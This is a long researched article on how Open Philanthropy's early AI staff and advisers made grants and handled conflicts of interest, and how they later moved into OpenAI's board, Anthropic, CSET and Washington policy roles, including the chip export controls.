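# Where Open Philanthropy's early AI staff and advisers went, and what it meant for AI governance

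## Open Philanthropy's early AI program and the people around it

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is an American grantmaker that advises Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, on how to give away their fortune. In 2015 it began to fund work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, which few other donors supported. A handful of staff and outside researchers ran the early program. Over the following decade, several of them founded or helped govern AI companies, ran a second large fund, led a Washington think tank, or tested AI models for the US government. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether this shared background has helped or harmed AI governance. The answer depends partly on who approved the early grants, whose technical judgment the approvers relied on, and how close they were to the people they funded.

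### Money and control

The organization grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. Karnofsky described its history in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017). In 2011, GiveWell set up a research arm called GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving opportunity, and worked on it with Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and made it a separate company on June 1, 2017. GiveWell recommended charities backed by strong evidence to many ordinary donors, while Open Philanthropy served a few very rich ones and accepted debatable bets if the possible benefit was large.

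Good Ventures paid for the staff as well as the grants. It recommended a grant of $2,453,548 to cover the project's last eight months inside GiveWell. According to Open Philanthropy's later account of its governance, Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied largely on Open Philanthropy's research and recommendations. From mid-2015, most of the money passed through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at another charity, and that charity makes the final legal decision. This is why Open Philanthropy speaks of "recommending" grants.

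In practice, the two people who signed off on grants were Karnofsky and Tuna, according to Karnofsky's *Projects, People and Processes* (2017). Neither was an AI researcher, so they needed others to tell them which technical work was good.

### Why AI became a priority

Open Philanthropy listed AI among its priority causes in March 2015, within a program on global catastrophic risks. That August it published a first survey, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), which the staff labeled shallow. It made a larger commitment in 2016, mainly of senior staff time, because Karnofsky saw few projects ready for large grants.

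In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) built the case on "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He called that figure moderately robust and said he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more.

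In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky applied Open Philanthropy's three tests for choosing a cause: importance, neglectedness and tractability. On importance, he distinguished misuse, where a government or terrorist group turns powerful AI against others, from accidents, where a capable system pursues a badly specified goal and people cannot easily stop it. He judged the cause neglected because few machine-learning researchers worked on such risks and he knew of no comparably large private donor except Elon Musk, whose attention had moved to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory. Tractability had long been his main doubt, because he had assumed that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be useless. The 20-year estimate weakened that assumption, as did conversations about specific open problems,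 such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward signal.

Much therefore depended on the estimate, which relied heavily on the views of a few people. Karnofsky looked at surveys of AI experts, which gave a similar figure, but he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all young machine-learning researchers. He described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The three worked with three other early-career researchers on a list of "core open problems" in AI, and the group's combined views implied a chance of at least 10 percent.

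Karnofsky acknowledged the weakness of this method, warning that his advisers and the effective altruism community might form an "echo chamber" around him. As a check, the staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers outside their circle and spoke with 25. Karnofsky reported fewer strong skeptics than he had expected, but also that a few prominent researchers whom he suspected of skepticism had declined to talk. The check was therefore weakest at capturing the views of likely skeptics, which he most needed. The forecast has held up well, and AI progress since 2016 makes 10 percent look cautious if anything. That supports the advisers' technical judgment, though it doesn't show whether they were the right people to judge particular grants.

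The early program had much less to offer on government. Karnofsky thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", since it might slow useful systems or push research abroad. He wanted to support careful policy analysis, even if the analysts ended up arguing against regulation for the foreseeable future. A year later, Dewey (2017) described a plan for technical research in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, which was to fund professors, then their students, then workshops where they could meet. For AI strategy, the study of what governments and companies should do, he admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". He could find no academic discipline that already had the right people.

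### Who did what

Program officers found and investigated grants. Toner described the procedure in *Our Grantmaking So Far* in 2016. An officer who liked a proposal first collected basic facts, such as the amount, the purpose, the risks and other possible funders. The officer then needed permission to express "strong interest", so that applicants would not spend weeks on proposals that had no chance of being funded. After that, the officer and applicant settled the details, and senior staff made the final decision.

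By 2017 Open Philanthropy had added a "50/40/10" rule for approving grants. Approvers were supposed to agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to another 40 percent could go to grants they could imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10 percent was at the officer's discretion, subject to basic checks. Karnofsky defended this trust in individuals as the best way to find unusual opportunities, but conceded that it left room for decisions based on "relationships rather than merit".

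Daniel Dewey was still a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in August 2015. By 2016 he was Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI, a post he held until 2021, when several of the AI grantmakers left. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had joined in 2014, was a research analyst in 2015 and program officer for scientific research in 2016. He had a larger role in the AI program than his title suggests, because he also led the investigation of one of its most difficult early grants. Karnofsky, the executive director, was senior to both.

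Research analysts studied the questions behind the grants. Luke Muehlhauser was one of them by August 2015, after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that does mathematical work on AI safety. He reviewed expert surveys and the history of failed AI forecasts, and Karnofsky used both reviews in his estimate. Helen Toner was a research analyst in 2015 and by 2016 managed grantmaking logistics for the whole organization. She later became a senior research analyst and advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy, according to her profile at CSET, the Georgetown University think tank she now leads.

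Technical advisers worked elsewhere and shared their expertise with the staff. Amodei was one by 2015, when he helped to read applications for a grant competition. Paul Christiano first appears as an outside source in Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), the staff's published notes of a conversation with him that May. By September 2016, Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were all technical advisers.

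A 2016 decision about MIRI shows most clearly how much the advisers mattered. MIRI submitted five recent results. Two of the four advisers and one or two outside academics reviewed each of the four written papers. Dewey spent about 100 hours on the research agenda, and the advisers met Karnofsky, Dewey and Beckstead for a full day. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave MIRI $500,000 for one year.

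MIRI's application did badly even though MIRI belonged to the same community and one of the analysts had run it, which is evidence that Open Philanthropy wasn't simply funding its friends. But the staff also wrote that they and the advisers shared an intuition that safety research does best in close contact with cutting-edge work on AI capabilities. The staff guessed that safety researchers would do more good at top AI labs than in most other places. Two of the four advisers, Amodei and Olah, worked at such labs at the time. They may well have been right, but they were also recommending the kind of career they had chosen. Open Philanthropy acted on a similar view in 2017, when it made a grant to OpenAI and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

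### A small field and a shared paper

In 2015 the field was tiny. GiveWell estimated that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit, ran the first open competition for academic grants in AI safety, with $6 million from Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after Amodei and a program officer, Howie Lempel, read the first-round proposals and concluded that good ones would otherwise go unfunded. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), nearly 300 teams applied and 37 projects received funding.

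By October 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million in total to work on AI risk, according to a press article reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of that, $5.5 million was a single grant for Stuart Russell's new center at the University of California, Berkeley. A much later recruitment notice, *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, put one year's grants for technical AI safety alone at about $150 million.

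The paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which appeared in June 2016, brought many of the same people together. Its authors wanted to turn a speculative worry into ordinary machine-learning research. They described five problems: harmful side effects, "reward hacking" (scoring well without doing the intended task), supervision of systems too complex to check at every step, safe exploration, and reliable behavior in unfamiliar conditions. MIRI (2016) listed the six authors with their employers:

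| Author | Employer in 2016 | Tie to Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Technical adviser |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | Technical adviser |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Technical adviser; won a grant in the competition that Open Philanthropy co-funded |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Technical adviser |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | None listed |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | None listed |

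Karnofsky added a link to the paper to his case for funding AI safety, as further reading on the technical problems that made the cause tractable. Open Philanthropy also announced an interest in funding research on those problems. The same four advisers had therefore judged other people's research for Open Philanthropy and co-written the agenda it then wanted to support, and all but Christiano had also helped estimate how urgent the cause was. None of this was improper or hidden. So few people worked on the subject that the best-informed researchers were nearly always interested parties, and anyone who insisted on complete independence would have lost most of the expertise. But a mistake that all four advisers shared could go unnoticed at every stage.

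### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a real or apparent clash between someone's private interests and the duties of their job. Suppose a program officer receives an application from a charity whose director is her housemate. She may favor her housemate without meaning to, and rejected applicants may suspect favoritism even if there is none. Disclosure means telling the people who will approve the grant about the relationship, and recusal means handing the decision to a colleague with no such tie.

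In 2015 GiveWell disclosed, among other relationships, that Toner and another analyst shared a house with Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, while MIRI had two proposals in the Future of Life Institute competition. Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former coworker of Beckstead, who took part in the decision to co-fund it. Beckstead was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, another applicant. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff members.

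Outsiders can no longer count on such lists, because in August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. Investigators still had to disclose their ties internally. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* cites the privacy of staff and grantees, and adds that a ban on grants to personal contacts would rule out some of the best opportunities. The second point is persuasive in a field of this size, but it justifies making the grants, not keeping the ties private. The Long Term Future Fund, another funder in the same community, took the opposite approach in a draft policy, *Request for Feedback*. It planned to be very open about its conflicts of interest because it would seldom require recusal.

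Internal disclosure also does little when the person approving the grant has the conflict. Karnofsky was one of the two people who approved grants and a close friend of three of the advisers, so Tuna was the only other check at that level. The rules are stricter today. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, investigators update a list of their relationships at least once a year, and the legal team can require an independent reviewer or a recusal. The organization also generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, because a board member owes loyalty to the grantee as well. Karnofsky took on both obligations when he joined OpenAI's board in 2017, the first of several posts that gave members of this group a direct say over AI companies or policy.

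| Years | Person | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Holden Karnofsky | Board member, OpenAI |
| From 2019 | Helen Toner | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University; now its executive director |
| From 2021 | Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive, Anthropic |
| From 2021 | Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center, whose model-testing group became METR |
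| 2021–2023 | Helen Toner | Board member, OpenAI |
| 2022 | Nick Beckstead | Chief executive, Future Fund, the grantmaking program of the FTX Foundation |
| From 2024 | Paul Christiano | US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation); later OpenAI's board |
| From 2025 | Holden Karnofsky | Staff member, Anthropic |

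## Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, 2017 to 2021

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He later said in an interview that part of the grant was a board seat for Open Philanthropy "for a few years", so that it could help with OpenAI's governance at an important early stage. The grant was four times the total that Open Philanthropy had given to work on AI risk by October 2016, and sixty times what it gave MIRI that year.

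In June 2015, well before the grant, Sam Altman proposed to Musk that Moskovitz help govern OpenAI, which was then only a plan. Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator at the time, suggested a group of five, with himself, Musk, Bill Gates and Pierre Omidyar as the other members. Musk agreed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange. The plan was never carried out, and OpenAI began in December 2015 with Musk and Altman as its only directors.

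### Family and professional ties

When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, two of its four technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked there. Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister, Daniela, and they married in August 2017, according to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* adds that Karnofsky and the two Amodeis lived together, but doesn't say when.

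These ties were public knowledge. In April 2017 a reader commenting on a blog post about the grant began by disclosing a friendship with "the strongest link" between the two organizations. In a later online discussion, a critic took no position on whether the grant was unprincipled but thought it damaged trust. The critic argued that if funders avoided even the appearance of impropriety, outsiders would not have to judge how suspicious each grant was. Open Philanthropy could have met part of this objection by publishing who had approved the grant and who had recused themselves.

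Neither organization appears to have said publicly whether Karnofsky recused himself from approving the grant, or later from any vote on OpenAI's board. If he did recuse himself from the grant, only Tuna was left to approve it. Even the two advisers who worked elsewhere, Olah and Steinhardt, had recently co-written research with the two advisers at OpenAI.

The conflict became harder to manage after the grant. Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018, and Dario became a vice president there in 2019. Karnofsky could have recused himself from a single grant decision, but a director supervises management for years, and the people he supervised now included his wife and brother-in-law.

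### What a director could do

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its board has the final say. The directors hire and can fire the chief executive, approve budgets and large transactions, and usually elect new directors. They act by majority vote, so no director can give orders alone. Each director gets information, a chance to object before a decision is final, and one vote. Directors also have a legal duty to serve the nonprofit's mission, regardless of whose donation got them the seat.

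OpenAI's founders had also wanted the board to decide whether to release technology that might endanger humanity. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before any such release. A director worried about safety would have had good reason to want a vote on these decisions.

Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017, according to the tax filings that Loeber collected. The others were Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Clark, who had all helped to found or run the organization. Musk left in February 2018. LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, Sue Yoon and Tasha McCauley joined over the rest of that year, giving outsiders a majority over staff. The filings listed eight directors by the end of 2020.

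### The argument over becoming a for-profit

The emails record only one specific position of Karnofsky's, and it concerns OpenAI's structure. In 2017 the founders concluded that they would need far more money than donors were likely to give, and they negotiated with Musk over a for-profit company. The talks collapsed that September because Musk wanted control. On September 22 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, sent him a summary of a conversation with Altman. Altman had told her that "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes "Holden" to be Karnofsky, which fits the rest of the message.

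This is Zilis's summary of Altman's account, so it is weak evidence of what Karnofsky said, but better evidence that Altman took Karnofsky's objection seriously enough to put a figure on it. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for another 18 months, but the quarrel with Musk had already ended the talks, and Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis that they would continue with the nonprofit. Karnofsky may have made that choice easier by suggesting that more donations were available, but the emails don't show that he caused it.

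Musk suspended his quarterly payments to OpenAI in 2017, and Altman later testified that this left it with "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running report of the trial that names Good Ventures among the major donors.

OpenAI created its for-profit company in March 2019, while Karnofsky was on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose primary legal obligation was to OpenAI's charter. In the charter, drafted in 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious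 project that was close to building artificial general intelligence and to help it instead.

The change made a director's job more important and more difficult. The board had governed a research charity, where nobody stood to get rich from its decisions, but it now governed a company whose investors and staff could lose a great deal if the directors put safety ahead of revenue. To protect the board's judgment, OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the company at one time, and let only directors without stakes vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a later document about OpenAI's structure, describes the 2019 safeguards as meant to ensure that the charitable mission came first.

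Karnofsky later wrote that he had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the second rule covered a spouse's stake. If it did, the rule would have barred him from the votes in which an independent director mattered most; otherwise, it had a large gap. Knowing which was true would have helped outsiders judge how independent the board was.

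Little else is known about what Karnofsky did in his four years on the board. In the online discussion, a participant who was apparently Moskovitz said that Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He added that legal limits might prevent anyone from saying more, and that it is hard to show what difference any one board member makes. Another participant recalled hearing from someone at Open Philanthropy that the seat had led to positive changes, which a nondisclosure agreement kept her from describing. Both accounts come from the funder's side, and neither includes a specific decision that went differently because of him. No public evidence connects him to the wording of the charter, though its content and timing make it a plausible example. Other people at OpenAI also raised such concerns. In January 2018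 Altman reported that members of the safety team had objected to a plan to raise money by selling a cryptocurrency, and OpenAI dropped the plan.

### Whether the $30 million mattered

Critics of the grant fear that it sped up AI. Karnofsky accepted in his interview that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. The dispute is therefore mainly about what OpenAI would have done without the money.

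Moskovitz, if he was the writer, had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky before answering. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". Without it, he thought, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have held its 2019 fundraising round and created the for-profit company earlier. Other early donors might also have given more. In his account, Altman offered the board seat more as an invitation, with "no worries if not", than as a way to close a deal. The writer hoped the funders' involvement had actually slowed things down.

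The first claim is clearly right, since OpenAI had been operating for 15 months when the grant arrived. But as another participant pointed out, most critics believed that without the grant OpenAI would have moved more slowly, because it would have had less money or accepted worse terms from investors, not that it would never have existed. This participant considered a board seat a significant concession and took it as a sign that OpenAI's alternatives were not very good. The funder replied that young companies routinely give seats to major investors. Altman's 2015 proposal supports this reply, because it offered Moskovitz a place in OpenAI's governance before any grant was under discussion.

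A third participant made a more careful case against the grant. They argued that frontier research is unpredictable, so more money means more attempts at a breakthrough. If each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. On this account, OpenAI needed a breakthrough to persuade Microsoft to invest on a large scale, and an extra $30 million paid for 30 more attempts. The participant conceded that this would raise the chance of a breakthrough only slightly if OpenAI had access to much more money than that.

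The argument depends heavily on how much other money OpenAI had. Open Philanthropy said that OpenAI could in theory draw on up to $1 billion pledged by its first backers. If all that money had been available, the grant would have changed almost nothing, because 1,000 draws from the urn already make a breakthrough nearly certain. But most of the pledged money was never paid. Musk had suggested the figure in November 2015 so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported that he gave less than $45 million and all other donors together gave somewhat more than $90 million. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's $30 million leaves roughly $105 million. On the urn's invented odds, the grant would then have raised the chance of a breakthrough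 from about 65 percent to about 74 percent.

The grant probably mattered most in its first year. In November 2017 Musk complained to Brockman and Sutskever that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash. Brockman's notes, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), also record him saying that "dustin donated but doesn't even show up personally". Musk's lawyers put his total donations at $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. If he had given nearly all of that by November, everyone else had given about $16 million. Assuming Open Philanthropy paid its grant in equal annual installments, its $10 million for the year would, by this rough calculation, have been more than half of what everyone else gave.

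OpenAI could have used $10 million to buy computing power. In July 2017, Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, to 5,000. He estimated that the hardware would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. One annual payment of $10 million would have covered most of the hardware. Computing power was also cheap for OpenAI in this period. In September 2016, Microsoft proposed to provide $60 million worth for $10 million.

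Some evidence points the other way. Sutskever wrote in the same message that the main bottleneck was the number of smart people trying out ideas. Brockman wrote in his November notes that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The notes were private, which makes the remark more credible, though he also put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at up to $150 million. In January 2018 he reported some appetite for donations among the people he had approached, and a "very large appetite for investments". This suggests that OpenAI would have turned to investors sooner if donations had run out. Microsoft, which had its own reasons to want a strong AI laboratory, later invested $13 billion, more than 400 times the grant.

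The records suggest that the grant helped OpenAI modestly in a year when cash was scarce, and that Open Philanthropy was too quick to dismiss the possibility that it would speed up AI progress. The effect on overall progress was probably small, since investors would have supplied the money within a year or two. Turning to investors earlier might also have been worse for governance. In the autumn of 2017 the obvious source of large sums was Musk, who wanted majority ownership and the post of chief executive. Because Open Philanthropy asked for only one board seat, its grant left the founders freer to refuse him.

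OpenAI gained an endorsement as well as money. The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), argued that if the sum was not meaningful to OpenAI, then it must have wanted the endorsement. By giving so much, Open Philanthropy was vouching for OpenAI as a venture in safety as well as capability. The financial records show that the money was meaningful, which weakens his premise, but his point about endorsement still holds. The best-known funder of AI safety had joined OpenAI's board, and researchers who worried about the risks could reasonably take that as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work. The emails don't show how large this effect was, but it may have been larger than the effect of the money.

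### Leaving the board

Karnofsky left the board in the fall of 2021. According to Loeber, he cited a potential conflict of interest, because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, with her brother. OpenAI did not announce his departure and the exact date is unknown, but his name disappeared from the list of directors on its website between October and November. If that list was roughly accurate, he remained a director for some months while his wife was building Anthropic. The list may have been inaccurate, since it omitted Helen Toner, his former colleague at Open Philanthropy, for a time after OpenAI announced that she was joining the board.

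One critic later called the seat probably among the most important assets of people worried about AI safety, and was surprised that nobody had fought to keep it. But a commenter on Loeber's timeline noted that the agreement had guaranteed the seat for only three years, so Open Philanthropy's claim to it had lapsed in 2020. Karnofsky could also hardly have stayed on the board while married to the president of a competitor. The more useful criticism is of the decision to give him the seat in 2017. His closeness to people at OpenAI helped him understand the organization, but it also meant that he would have to leave if his family left on bad terms. A representative without relatives there could have stayed on. In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its policies for managing the risks of more powerful models.

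## Helen Toner and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it, but her main job was already in Washington, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which she had helped found. CSET is a Georgetown University think tank that studies AI and other technologies for the US government, and Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of it. In 2017 Dewey had admitted that Open Philanthropy didn't know how to build a field of AI strategy. With CSET, launched two years later, it made a large bet on hiring people whom national security officials already trusted and giving them time to study AI.

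Toner had a degree in chemical engineering and a diploma in languages from the University of Melbourne. After leaving Open Philanthropy she lived in Beijing, apparently in 2018, and studied China's AI industry as a research affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Few AI grantmakers had this kind of experience. In June 2019, according to CSET, she testified on AI competition with China before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

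### A think tank built around Jason Matheny

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET, nearly twice what it had given OpenAI. Luke Muehlhauser, Toner's former colleague, investigated the grant and announced it in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). Georgetown University housed CSET in its School of Foreign Service and, in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown*, promoted it as the largest American center for AI and policy.

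The founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. He was also a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy's grant write-up, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, shows that the decision rested heavily on him. Open Philanthropy's staff had asked defense and intelligence leaders about his reputation. The staff thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and believed he shared their interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost.

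Most of the founding team came from government or security studies. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source division, Dewey Murdick had worked on data at the Department of Homeland Security, and Ben Buchanan taught cybersecurity at Georgetown. Toner became director of strategy and plans. She was the only one of the seven team members listed by Open Philanthropy who had worked there.

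Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action on AI to grow, and thought the details of that action would matter a great deal. It also worried that security officials in Washington cared too much about technological superiority, as former Navy secretary Richard Danzig had warned in *Technology Roulette*, a report that Open Philanthropy had paid to publicize. A country can be ahead of its rivals and still have an accident with its own systems, or start an arms race in which each side fears that it must strike first. Open Philanthropy hoped that CSET would make officials take these dangers seriously.

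Open Philanthropy's staff also worried that useful advice might not be possible yet, and that CSET might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI. Open Philanthropy listed regulation among the risks of the grant in 2019, though critics later accused it of buying regulation.

### How independent CSET could be

A university gives a think tank some protection from its funder. Georgetown receives the money and employs the staff, so a donor cannot dismiss a researcher whose findings it dislikes. Under CSET's *Funding Policy*, policymakers' questions and staff proposals determine the research agenda, and employees must tell their managers about outside interests and relationships that overlap with their work. CSET records these in an internal register and can respond to a conflict by disclosing it in a report or taking someone off a project.

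These rules cover the interests of individual employees. They do much less to address an organization's reliance on one donor, and the policy sets no limit on any donor's share of the budget. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation was the other notable early funder, but the foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a 2019 grant of only $2 million, for the program on AI and cybersecurity.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Term |
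|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million | Five years |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2 million | Two years |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | Not stated |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38.92 million | Three years |
| October 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 | One year |

Open Philanthropy's three grants total about $102 million. A donor that large doesn't need to interfere with any particular report to influence the center's work, because everyone on the staff knows who will decide on the next grant.

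Long grants reduce this pressure, since researchers with several years of funding can choose topics without worrying about the next application. Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, made this argument when CSET announced the 2021 money. He told The Hoya, a student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one validated CSET's work and its effects on policy (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). That fairly describes how a good funder behaves, but it also means that Open Philanthropy was judging whether CSET's effects on policy were good.

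Open Philanthropy had written that if Matheny left, it would need to reconsider its support for the center. He left for the White House in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy recommended the $38.92 million, which was more per year than the launch grant. By then it evidently trusted the center as well as Matheny. Toner's presence may have helped, though there is no public evidence that she took part in the negotiations.

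### From a paper on chips to export controls

CSET's clearest route to policy began with research on computer chips. In a 2020 paper, its researchers Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why advanced AI depends on specialized processors. These chips do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which makes them tens to thousands of times more efficient for AI than general-purpose chips. Developers who can buy only older chips can use more of them, but this soon becomes prohibitively expensive. Only a few companies, mainly in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, could design or make the best chips, and they depended on equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Khan and Mann concluded that the United States and its allies could use export controls to influence who developed advanced AI.

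In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The policy closely followed the paper's logic. CSET's annual report (2026) calls the paper "seminal", though CSET is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

The best evidence of a connection is that people moved from CSET to the White House. Matheny, CSET's founding director, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes government records showing that he hired Buchanan from CSET and asked him to help with AI policy. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports, a policy CSET had published the case for.

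Citations are weaker evidence of CSET's influence. In 2021 CSET listed the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI among the bodies that had cited its research. But Matheny sat on that commission while he ran CSET, so the commission's use of CSET's work is little evidence of how widely the research spread on its own merits.

Officials could also have reached the same policy without CSET. The first Trump administration had already restricted chip supplies to the Chinese company Huawei, so officials knew how to use such restrictions before CSET's staff joined them. Matheny had left the White House four months before the 2022 rules came out. CSET probably improved the design of the controls and supplied people who could defend it, but the public evidence doesn't show that the controls would have failed without CSET.

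The Washington Examiner raised a different concern, that an investor in Anthropic had funded the think tank whose former staff promoted a policy Anthropic wanted. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first fundraising round, worth $124 million, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the chip controls. The dates make corruption unlikely, however. Khan and Mann published their paper before Anthropic existed, and Open Philanthropy had committed its first $55 million a year before that. The Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He could have done this years earlier, when people his foundation had funded were working on AI policy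 in the White House.

It is less clear whether the controls served Open Philanthropy's original purpose. Open Philanthropy had created CSET partly because officials were too attached to technological superiority, yet CSET's best-known contribution helped the United States keep its lead over China. A supporter could argue that a larger lead gives American developers more time to be careful, but that lead can also convince Chinese leaders that they are in a race. The security experts CSET hired brought their profession's priorities with them, so CSET was not simply repeating its funder's opinions to Washington.

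In 2025, CSET analysts examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by China's military to identify its suppliers. They found newer commercial vendors working alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. The Wall Street Journal covered the study, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech at a CSET conference based partly on it. According to CSET, the findings also informed congressional oversight of chip exports. Moolenaar's appearance shows that an influential legislator was paying attention to the research, but not that it changed his views.

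### RAND and the funded staff in Washington

In July 2022 Matheny became president of RAND, a think tank that has advised the US military since the 1940s. Politico reported that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biological threats. RAND's annual revenue exceeds $300 million, most of it from government, so unlike CSET, it could have survived without Open Philanthropy's grants. Its new work on AI probably depended more on them.

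Brendan Bordelon examined this network in Politico in October 2023, focusing mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded by former CSET researcher Remco Zwetsloot. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start.

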